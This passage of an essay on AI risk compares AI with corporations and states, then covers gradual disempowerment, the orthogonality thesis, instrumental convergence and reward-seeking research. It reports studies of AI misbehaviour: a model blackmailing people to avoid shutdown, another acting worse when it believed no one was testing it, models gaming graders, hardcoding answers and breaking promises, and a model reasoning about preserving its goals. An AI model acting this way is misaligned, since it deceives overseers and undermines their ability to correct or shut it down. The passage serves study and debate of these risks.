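Even a large firm's goal is less definite than "maximize profit". Kuipers quotes a 1919 American court decision, Dodge v. Ford, which held that a corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. He points out that directors may legally consider employees, customers, the community and the environment if they can justify this by shareholders' long-term interests. For example, a company that owns a lot of coastal property could spend money on fighting climate change. Firms therefore pursue profit partly because of a legal rule, which legislators could change, and partly out of habit, because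 managers believe the rule is stricter than it is.

Whether a state meets the conditions for having a goal depends on the issue and the moment. A government that negotiates a treaty has intelligence reports, agreed aims, and diplomats who act on them. But one ministry may subsidize tobacco farming while another pays for a campaign against smoking. In a civil war, two groups with opposite aims both claim to be the state.

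A civilization hardly meets the conditions for having goals. It has enormous knowledge and power, but no procedure turns its members' wishes into common aims. Nobody can vote, sign a contract or give an order on behalf of Western civilization. People burned coal and oil for heat, light and transport, and this warmed the climate. An observer who inferred humanity's goals from its effects on the atmosphere would wrongly conclude that it preferred a hotter planet.

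"A civilization's goals" may mean what most of its members want, what its most powerful organizations pursue, or where it is heading, regardless of what anyone wants. In an arms race these can all differ: most people want peace, each government wants to be stronger than its neighbours, and events may lead to a war that no one intended. Comparing an AI to a civilization can therefore suggest how much the AI could do, but not what its motives would be. Someone who expects a civilization-sized AI to expand because civilizations have expanded is treating a historical trend as a goal. Firms and states do have aims that could be compared with an AI's, but those aims came from their own people, laws and rivals.

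### Corporations as misaligned superintelligences

Several writers think that the world already contains powerful artificial agents with the wrong goals, namely corporations. On this view, a corporation pursues profit, which is much simpler than the many things people care about. It can do work that no individual could, it can last indefinitely, and it has enough money to influence the laws that are supposed to restrain it. They conclude that we can learn about misaligned superintelligence from the history of corporations instead of speculating.

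Kuipers made much of this argument without calling corporations superintelligent. He wrote that companies such as Exxon and Halliburton negotiate with sovereign states as peers, and that corporations respond to threats by influencing how people vote. In the dystopian future he described, humans survive, as chickens and dairy cows have, but are no longer in charge. He thought people could avoid this outcome because corporations can lawfully behave as responsible members of society, and many do.

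Two science fiction writers popularized a sharper version in December 2017. Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to grow more of them. Chiang thought this was a good description of corporations, which pursue a goal single-mindedly with no insight into whether it is worth pursuing. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his conclusion that technology capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

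The same month, Charles Stross told a conference of hackers in Leipzig that people had invented AI some time between 1553 and 1844. He meant "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations", as DeLong quotes him in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). Boing Boing (2017) summarized Stross's view as a warning about machines that optimize for one kind of growth above all moral considerations.

Both writers also suggested that billionaires who fear AI are projecting the behaviour of their own companies onto computers. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out how much of Chiang's essay relies on this idea. The idea may be true of some billionaires, but it isn't evidence about AI, because a ruthless machine could be possible even if running a ruthless company makes it easier to imagine.

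The political scientist David Runciman extended the argument to states in *The Handover* (2023). The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Handing Over Control with David Runciman* summarizes his thesis that humans started building robots a few hundred years ago, called states and corporations, which have made us richer, safer and healthier but may yet destroy us. Kirkus Reviews' *The Handover* quotes him as calling them "both like and unlike AIs". Paschal Donohoe (2023), an Irish government minister who reviewed the book, objected that states and corporations have no life of their own and do not exist independently of voters or shareholders. They do need some voters or shareholders, but a company can outlive every shareholder it started with.

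Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, takes a more optimistic view. He said in a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because all of these can do things that people cannot do alone. Bostrom's definition is much stricter, and no existing organization meets it. One of Weyl's examples is the Kaizen system in Japan after the Second World War, in which factory workers received carefully chosen information about the wider production process and used it to improve their own part.

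Weyl thinks that engineers make AI systems dangerous when they separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that would keep them stable. In his view, this also makes the systems less useful, because they are no longer part of how people work. But kaizen would work just as well in a cigarette factory, so human feedback does not guarantee a good purpose.

### Yudkowsky's replies

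Yudkowsky's Arbital article on corporations compares them with a *paperclip maximizer*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The article grants that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have behaved psychopathically towards the outside world. But people run corporations, and those people might balk at turning everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. A corporation rarely acts in a unified way against the personal interests of all its directors, employees and shareholders.

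Employees' ability to refuse harmful work is a good reason to expect a company to stop short of killing everybody. It is a much weaker reason to expect the company to behave well, since tobacco companies found plenty of people willing to make and sell cigarettes. Employees are most likely to refuse when the victims would include themselves and their families, and less likely when the harm is slow or falls on strangers.

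Arbital also argues that corporations, unlike a hypothetical paperclip maximizer, don't pursue any goal consistently. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of being personally sued, or because of other things going on in their life. Companies sometimes act as if they want to survive, but sometimes as if their executives are lazy in the face of competition.

A corporation is constrained by rivals of its own size, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and the public, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff and at least as well. The law can also punish managers personally. If a chief executive had a competitor murdered, the company might gain, but the executive would risk prison. An AI that could think much faster than everyone around it, or defeat them all, would be much less constrained.

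The article concludes that corporations do not show that superintelligent AI would be safe. One also cannot dismiss worries about AI by calling corporations "the real danger" without first arguing that superintelligent AI is harmless or sufficiently improbable. Chiang and Stross could accept all of this and still be right that companies do serious harm, but that claim is about companies and does not depend on AI.

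### Why human collectives need people

Yudkowsky's replies all depend on people inside or around the corporation. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander imagines what happens as people leave a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The customers include a mother who needs a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved also wants something else.

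The company then replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an algorithm. Each replacement makes it more profitable. Later, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The company's official goal hasn't changed, but nobody in the business now has any use for what it makes.

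*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to explain why societies serve human interests as well as they do. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies mostly make things people want because people have money to spend, which they earn mainly by doing work that companies need.

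States also depend on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and motivated troops gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and they can refuse. Ideas depend on people too, and a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This dependence limits how far even an unkind company or government can neglect everyone it relies on, but it has not prevented slavery or genocide.

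Countries whose governments live on oil revenue, which political scientists call *rentier states*, show what can happen when a government needs its people less. These governments raise little tax from citizens, who in turn have less say in politics, and they can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens AI systems process, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a rich country whose government spends heavily on its citizens. The Saudi case instead suggests that people can lose political influence without becoming poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so dependence on taxpayers is not the only thing that keeps a government accountable.

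### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how far any system, whether an AI or an economy, satisfies what humans want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
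3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Misalignment in one system can spread to others, as when a company uses its wealth to influence regulation.
6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

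This can happen even if no AI rebels and each one does exactly what its owner asks. A company that has a person check every decision will lose business to a rival that lets AI decide in seconds. Young people may stop training for careers they expect AI to take over, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and another reason to use AI.

The change could begin while people still hold all the jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. These teams could drive out people who work without AI if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

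Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. If people's total income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would be richer, but their share of the economy would fall to a fiftieth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. Under *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making food unaffordable even while entertainment was nearly free.

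One objection is that societies have checks and balances. If AI takes people's wages, for instance, the government can tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Suppose wages now supply 80% of a government's revenue, and AI profits later supply 95%. A general strike that would once have cost the government most of its revenue would then cost it at most 5%, and the strikers would depend on the government for their income. They could still vote, but they would have lost much of their leverage over the government.

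### Replies to the argument

*Ascended Economy?* contains an objection to its own scenario of an economy that runs without people. The first companies had to sell to humans, the next could sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of production should end with a person who wants something. An economy without people would need a closed loop, such as one company trading its steel for another's mining robots, and nobody has a reason to set up such a loop on purpose.

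Alexander thinks it could still go wrong if a loop formed by accident, or if a very long chain gradually drifted from its original purpose. If each of a hundred companies in a chain served its customer's purpose 99% faithfully, and the errors multiplied, only about 37% of the original purpose would survive. The objection also assumes that people will still have money to spend. They might, if they owned the AI companies, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes fast. His example is England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

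Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He argues that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and has society slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organize, resist and fight over AI, possibly long before it can replace them. Merely expecting to be replaced might be enough to make them act, just as customers who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

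He is right that history rarely follows a smooth trend. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that companies and states would have growing reasons to stop them from doing so. Conflict could also make things worse, since a government that fears a rival or a rebellion has more reason to automate its army.

Other writers treat the outcome as a political choice. Arbel and colleagues, who propose letting AIs run companies that humans own, reply that the profits from automating human work will go somewhere regardless, and that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy" with much measured activity and very little human control, but it also describes forces that could prevent one, such as people using AI simulations to gain the experience they used to get as junior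 employees.

The claim that the loss would be permanent needs the most support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers separately whether people could still regain their influence after handing over a great deal of work. A country that lets AI run its tax office has lost some control, but it can regain that control if it still has officials who know how to do the job and a government willing to hire them.

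Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. They suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind others. They also admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. People can bargain for these remedies most effectively while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, but they may see little reason to bargain until that has begun to change.

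## Why ability does not settle what a system wants

An AI system could one day match a government's abilities without the people, laws and rivals that give a government its aims. Predicting how the system would use those abilities would therefore require other evidence about its goals.

### An adviser and a new country

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei turns this problem into an exercise. His country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027, and the reader plays the national security adviser of a major state, who has to assess it. The geniuses take ten mental steps in the time anyone else needs for one, so if the adviser spends a month on the assessment, they do ten months' worth of thinking in that time.

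Amodei gives the adviser five things to worry about:

- The country may have hostile intentions, and may be able to dominate the world militarily.
- It may follow instructions, like a nation of mercenaries, and terrorists may use some of its people to cause destruction.
- A dictator or a rogue company may have built it, and may use it to seize power.
- It may trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment elsewhere.
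- It may change the world so fast that other societies become unstable.

The country has the same abilities in every case, but its goals and who controls it vary. A hostile country calls for defence, an obedient one for rules about who may give it orders, and a peaceful one for help to people who lose their jobs. An adviser who knew only how clever the newcomers were could not choose between these policies.

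Amodei thinks a competent adviser would call the country perhaps the most serious security threat in a century. That seems right, since governments have to prepare for what a neighbour could do before they know what it intends. But they also have to estimate its intentions, and they can't infer these from its abilities alone, because such clever minds would not necessarily be wise or kind.

### The orthogonality thesis

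*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and goals are the two axes of a graph, possible minds fill nearly the whole graph.

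By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The argument is that this skill works in the same way whatever the end is. Decision theorists describe an ideal planner as one that chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *s*, and U(*s*) is how much the planner values that outcome. A more intelligent planner estimates the probabilities more accurately and considers more actions, but neither improvement changes U. Similarly, if a programmer reverses the sign of the scores a chess program gives to positions, the program will look for the quickest way to lose, with the same skill it used to apply to winning.

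Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every fact and still want what it wanted before. But Bostrom doesn't depend on Hume, because even if some beliefs do motivate action, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, notes how important this reply is to his defence of the thesis, which requires only that someone *could* build an AI with stable and overwhelming final goals.

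The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. People on any income could in principle live in any district of a city, but income still predicts where they live. Similarly, the thesis would be true whether training produced intelligence and good intentions together nearly every time or hardly ever. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal, such as respect for humans.

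*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim but then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than it is. The criticism is fair when someone cites the thesis as evidence that an AI will be hostile. But the modest claim is enough to rebut the view that a superintelligent AI is bound to be good.

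Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that only wants to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That was a natural guess in 2012, when one could imagine a programmer writing the goal by hand. Developers now train models on vast amounts of human writing, and a large language model has no separate component where someone could look up or replace its goal. Training that makes such a model more capable may also change its goals, so whether greater ability comes with particular goals in practice depends on the training.

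### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

The most common objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would realize that cruelty is wrong and would therefore avoid it.

Among people, the ability to cause mass harm and the desire to do so seem rarely to go together. Amodei observes that anyone able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose, and that such people very rarely want to kill large numbers of strangers. This may have more to do with how people become experts than with intelligence itself. During the years of patient work it takes, they also acquire colleagues, families and reputations. An AI model can learn virology without acquiring any of these. Amodei also expects AI to weaken the link between ability and restraint among humans, by giving an expert's skill to people who have the motive for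 an attack but not the discipline.

Bostrom replies that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to obey them, an agent might be a superb planner and still lack whatever ability it takes to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose an agonizing operation on Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man may be brilliant at arranging his life around his preference, and anyone who wanted to predict what he would do would need to know that preference, whether or not it was rational.

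The reply shows that moral insight is not guaranteed, but an AI might still have it. Language models have read a lot of moral philosophy and can usually explain why an action would be wrong, but they may not act on this knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often judged an attack on a software project harmful when asked about it separately, yet carried out such attacks.

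### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object to how others use the orthogonality thesis. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk from the premises that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The argument concludes that such an AI might have a goal at odds with human existence, as they explain in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a summary for LessWrong readers.

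According to Müller and Cannon, "intelligence" has different meanings in the premises. To escape human control, an AI would need *general* intelligence, including the ability to step back from a task and consider its wider context. A program that only works out chess moves is easy to control, however well it plays, because it doesn't take account of the person who can switch it off. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill in pursuing a given goal. An AI with general intelligence could also reflect on whether its goal was worth pursuing, so it might not keep just any goal. The conclusion follows only if "intelligence" means the same thing in every premise, and in that case Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false.

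One reply is that instrumental intelligence may be enough to escape control. An AI that wants to finish its task, and knows that people may switch it off, has a reason to study those people and the building's power supply. It needs a broad understanding of the world, but only of what could help or hinder its task. Similarly, a general can consider weather, politics and public opinion when planning a campaign without ever asking whether the war is just.

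Another reply is that thinking about a goal doesn't always change it. An agent needs some standard to decide whether a goal is worth having, and it will often use the values it already has. A father can follow every step of an argument for caring equally about all children and still save his own child first.

These replies work best for an AI with a single dominant goal. People sometimes change their aims after reflection, partly because they have several and can judge one by another. An AI with many humanlike motives might do so too, and might reach better or worse conclusions than its developers did. Müller and Cannon also accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They agree with Bostrom that powerful AI can be dangerous, but disagree with him about whether this argument establishes an existential risk.

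### Why a human country is a poor guide

An adviser can predict a good deal about any human country before making contact with it. Its people need food and sleep, fear pain and death, love their children and resent unfair treatment. They grew up in families and learned from adults how to get along with others. Much of foreign policy relies on these shared traits. A threat to bomb a capital can deter a government because its members don't want to die, and when sanctions work, it is because people dislike being poor.

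Amodei concedes that the motives of his geniuses could be anything from obedient to alien. Bostrom explains that people tend to forget this because they compare minds by human standards. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem utterly different, but their brains were nearly identical, and they were close neighbours among all possible minds. Even a creature from another planet would probably have motives to do with food, injury and offspring, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these.

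Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently didn't consider whether a giant insect would be attracted to a woman. Someone who expects an AI to want territory or prestige because countries do may be making the same mistake.

The adviser would lose some useful evidence. An instance of a model may stop when a conversation ends, which happens millions of times a day. It may not mind this, so a threat to destroy it may have no effect. Its assurances are also hard to interpret because developers train models directly on how to talk about themselves. A model may say it means no harm because it has learned to say so.

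But the adviser could also investigate an AI in ways that are impossible with a foreign government. Researchers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, read the reasoning it writes, and alter its internal workings. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When the company's researchers altered a model internally to make it think it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse, so an adviser who had only watched it during tests would have judged it too favorably.

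An AI's goals also depend on how it acquired them. Researchers disagree about how this happens and about how far an AI would share human goals.

### Goals that help with almost any aim

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of an AI's goals without knowing its final goal. Suppose an AI wants only to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate more of them if it stays switched on, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear of death. If someone changed its goal to counting grains of sand, it would calculate fewer digits, so it also has a reason to protect its current goal. Greater intelligence, better technology and more computers would also help. These reasons also apply to an AI that wants to cure cancer or make paperclips. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same instrumental goals.

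Even a modest final goal may not prevent this. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them repeatedly. If each check removed 90% of the remaining doubt, a 10% chance of error would fall to 1% and then 0.1%, but never to zero, so an AI with no other goal would always have some reason to keep checking.

On this view, an AI would want many of the same resources as people, such as electricity, chips and money, but for different ends. This would make it a competitor. It might cooperate with people for as long as that was the best way to get what it wanted, but Bostrom warns that it could turn against them as soon as that changed.

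Bostrom also notes that these reasons have limits. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks advanced technology or whose rivals already own everything useful. An agent may also change its final goals deliberately, for example to make its promises believable. And intelligence is not always worth the resources it uses. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain.

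Amodei is sceptical of a related argument. As he describes it, developers train a model on many different tasks, gaining power helps with most of them, and so the model learns to seek power everywhere. He considers this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof, and says it assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In his experience, clean predictions about what models will learn from millions of training situations often turn out to be wrong.

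He does accept a more moderate argument. Models pick up many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some will be persistent and coherent, some will be destructive, and a few may be both. The argument doesn't require any particular story about power, and it gives a reason to worry without implying that disaster is likely.

Some recent evidence fits Bostrom's prediction about protecting goals. Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later versions of itself. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo Research warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. But the model did this only occasionally, and protecting goals it believes its developers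 want is very different from resisting them.

### Characters learned from human writing

Amodei has a different theory of where motives come from. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. To do this well, it has to learn how different kinds of people think and talk. Amodei argues that it thereby inherits a wide range of humanlike motivations, or *personas*. In his view, later training mostly selects one or more of these personas instead of creating a new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to do its work, so the model need not derive its methods purely from its goals.

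His best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude in environments where it could cheat, and told it not to. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had decided it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could, because this would help the researchers understand the environments. Claude could still cheat in the same ways, but cheating no longer implied that it was bad. If a model learned only which actions are rewarded, this change in instructions would probably not matter so much.

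If Amodei is right, an AI would share many human goals, including some terrible ones. Human writing depicts murderers as well as nurses, and it includes many stories in which an AI rebels against its makers. Amodei worries that a model might learn from these stories to expect itself to rebel. It might also take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else. A model could seek power because it had taken on a power-hungry character, even if it had never worked out that power is useful.

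Anthropic tries to choose Claude's character by training the model on a document the company calls a constitution, which describes the values of a good AI and explains the reasons for them. Amodei thought it feasible that by the end of 2026, Claude would almost never go against the spirit of this document. As the head of Anthropic, he has an interest in the method's success, but he also wants researchers to look inside models, because a model that is pleasant in ordinary conversation may behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

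The same behaviour can often fit more than one theory. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. It might have reasoned that it could not finish its work once it was switched off, or it might have done what an AI in a thriller would do. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A model that is playing a part may need a better character to play, but a model that reasons from its goals may do the same again in any character.

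### Learning to please the grader

After learning from human writing, models go through *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts a task, a *grader* scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is usually automated, such as a program that tests the model's code. Developers want the model to learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards.

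Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives an example in which a late version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data nearby indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

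On this theory, an AI shares human goals to the extent that graders reward them. It will be honest or dishonest depending on which it expects to score better. During training, it can look exactly like a model that cares about what its developers want, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. It is much harder to predict from this theory what the AI would do if it thought nobody was grading it.

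A reward-seeker in the strict sense wants a high score on its current task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are about as plausible and carry different risks. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely try to score well in ways nobody intended, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program or playing down problems in their work. It says this misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent, which makes it hard to infer one underlying goal.

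Højmark and colleagues are also less optimistic than Amodei about telling models that cheating is allowed. They cite evidence that this only partly solves the problem and can still lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

### Testing what o3 responded to

To find out whether a model is reward-seeking, researchers need to know whether changing its beliefs about the grader would change how it acts. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI could not simply tell the model what the grader wanted, because models often suspect a test. One model that did sided with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward this.

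The researchers instead wrote large numbers of fictional articles, papers and textbook passages, and trained the model on them until it treated their contents as fact. They made two copies of each model. One copy learned, for example, that the grader liked a compact style of writing loops in the programming language Python while users preferred the ordinary style. The other copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

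gap = (how often the first copy uses the compact style) − (how often the second copy does)

If the first copy uses the compact style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A single copy might use the style more often just because it had read so much about it, but comparing two copies largely cancels out this effect.

They applied the method to four versions of o3, which OpenAI had saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. As it progressed, the model sided increasingly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, how much the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little.

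Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who insist on honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

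| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early version. Someone who tested the models only under that condition would have concluded that training had made o3 more honest. The late version also showed a much larger gap than the early one on a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

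This is strong evidence that o3's beliefs about what the grader would reward came to influence its behaviour much more during that run. But while the rise was clear on some coding tests, results were mixed on others, and the researchers don't know why. The results also come from unfinished versions of one model, which had not had the safety training that a developer would normally add. The measure cannot distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal, so Bostrom's theory could still be part of the explanation.

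The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to have particular preferences. It usually identified the right preference, though a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average gap in the grader's favour was larger than in the original models, rising from 33 points to 86 for one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 for one based on Kimi K2.5.

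In December 2026, the LessWrong user vigji tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). This was a course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker.

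Reading a model's reasoning cannot replace such experiments. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. OpenAI also reports that late in the run, the reasoning about tests and oversight could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model may also recognize a test but misjudge what it rewards, for example by concluding that the testers want it to obey a dangerous instruction.

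### Why some traits spread in training

If training can produce reward-seeking in some models and not in others, it would help to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

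A trick that works in only one environment has fewer chances to earn a reward when a model's attempts are spread over more environments. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts at tasks, spread equally over 10 environments. The trick has 10,000 chances, while the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward has 100,000. If the same attempts cover 1,000 environments, the trick has only 100 chances and the general strategy still has 100,000.

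*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler mathematical model. Reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start of training can still come to dominate if the training is varied enough. In this model, each tenfold drop in the reasoning's starting frequency multiplies the variety required by roughly the same factor.

But trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy. If every grader rewarded exactly what users wanted, it and reward-seeking would score equally well, and variety would give neither an advantage. Reward-seeking does better only where graders make mistakes, for instance by passing a program that satisfies the tests but doesn't work. More accurate graders should therefore reduce its advantage, though Højmark and colleagues point out that better graders would not remove reward-seeking from a model that already had it. Van der Weij and colleagues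 have tested their framework on several kinds of training, but neither it nor the simpler model shows how common reward-seeking is in the AI systems people use today.

### Safe because it is weak

For now, some reassurance about AI comes from what models cannot do. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or the training meant to give them good intentions. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

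Amodei's adviser might likewise report that the new country had no navy and so was not dangerous. That would be good news, but the adviser would have to check again whenever the country built a ship. Evidence about the country's intentions might stay useful for longer, although intentions can change too. METR's judgement applies to the models Anthropic had in July and gives little reason to expect a much more capable model with the same motives to be safe.

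## Whether copies of an AI share goals

Suppose Amodei's adviser somehow learned exactly what one of the 50 million geniuses wanted. If the others were copies of it, the adviser might conclude that the whole country wanted the same thing and would act as one. But "sharing goals" can mean three different things:

- The AI's goals match ours. This is alignment, the subject of most safety research.
- The copies' goals match each other's. If somebody asked each copy what it was trying to do, they would all give the same answer.
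- The copies all serve one outcome. Each would accept a loss to itself if that made the outcome more likely.

Copies of an AI can have matching goals and still work toward different outcomes. Suppose a firm gives two copies of a model the same instruction, "Maximize the value of your own account." The words "your own" refer to a different account for each copy, so if a bargain appears on the market, each will try to buy it before the other does. If the firm had instead told both to maximize the value of account 17, they would work toward the same outcome.

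Agents with different goals can also serve one outcome. On a software team, one agent might write a program while another tries to break it, and both help improve the program. A group of paperclip maximizers would agree with each other perfectly and work for one outcome, but they wouldn't share any goal with us.

### Why copies might act as one

A copy starts with whatever goals the original had. *Superintelligence 5* reports that Bostrom lists this among the advantages of digital minds, since duplication could give them goals that are well aligned with one another. A firm that hires ten thousand people has to persuade them to care about its plans, and some will care more about getting promoted. A developer that makes ten thousand copies of a suitable AI may not have this problem.

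In the Arbital article on corporations, Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer could keep adding "perfectly cooperative and coordinated copies of itself" as more computing power became available. This seems right, because a paperclip maximizer's goal is about paperclips, not about who makes them. If giving its chips to another copy would produce more paperclips, a copy would do so. But if an AI wanted above all to keep itself running, each of its copies would have a reason to hold on to its own chips.

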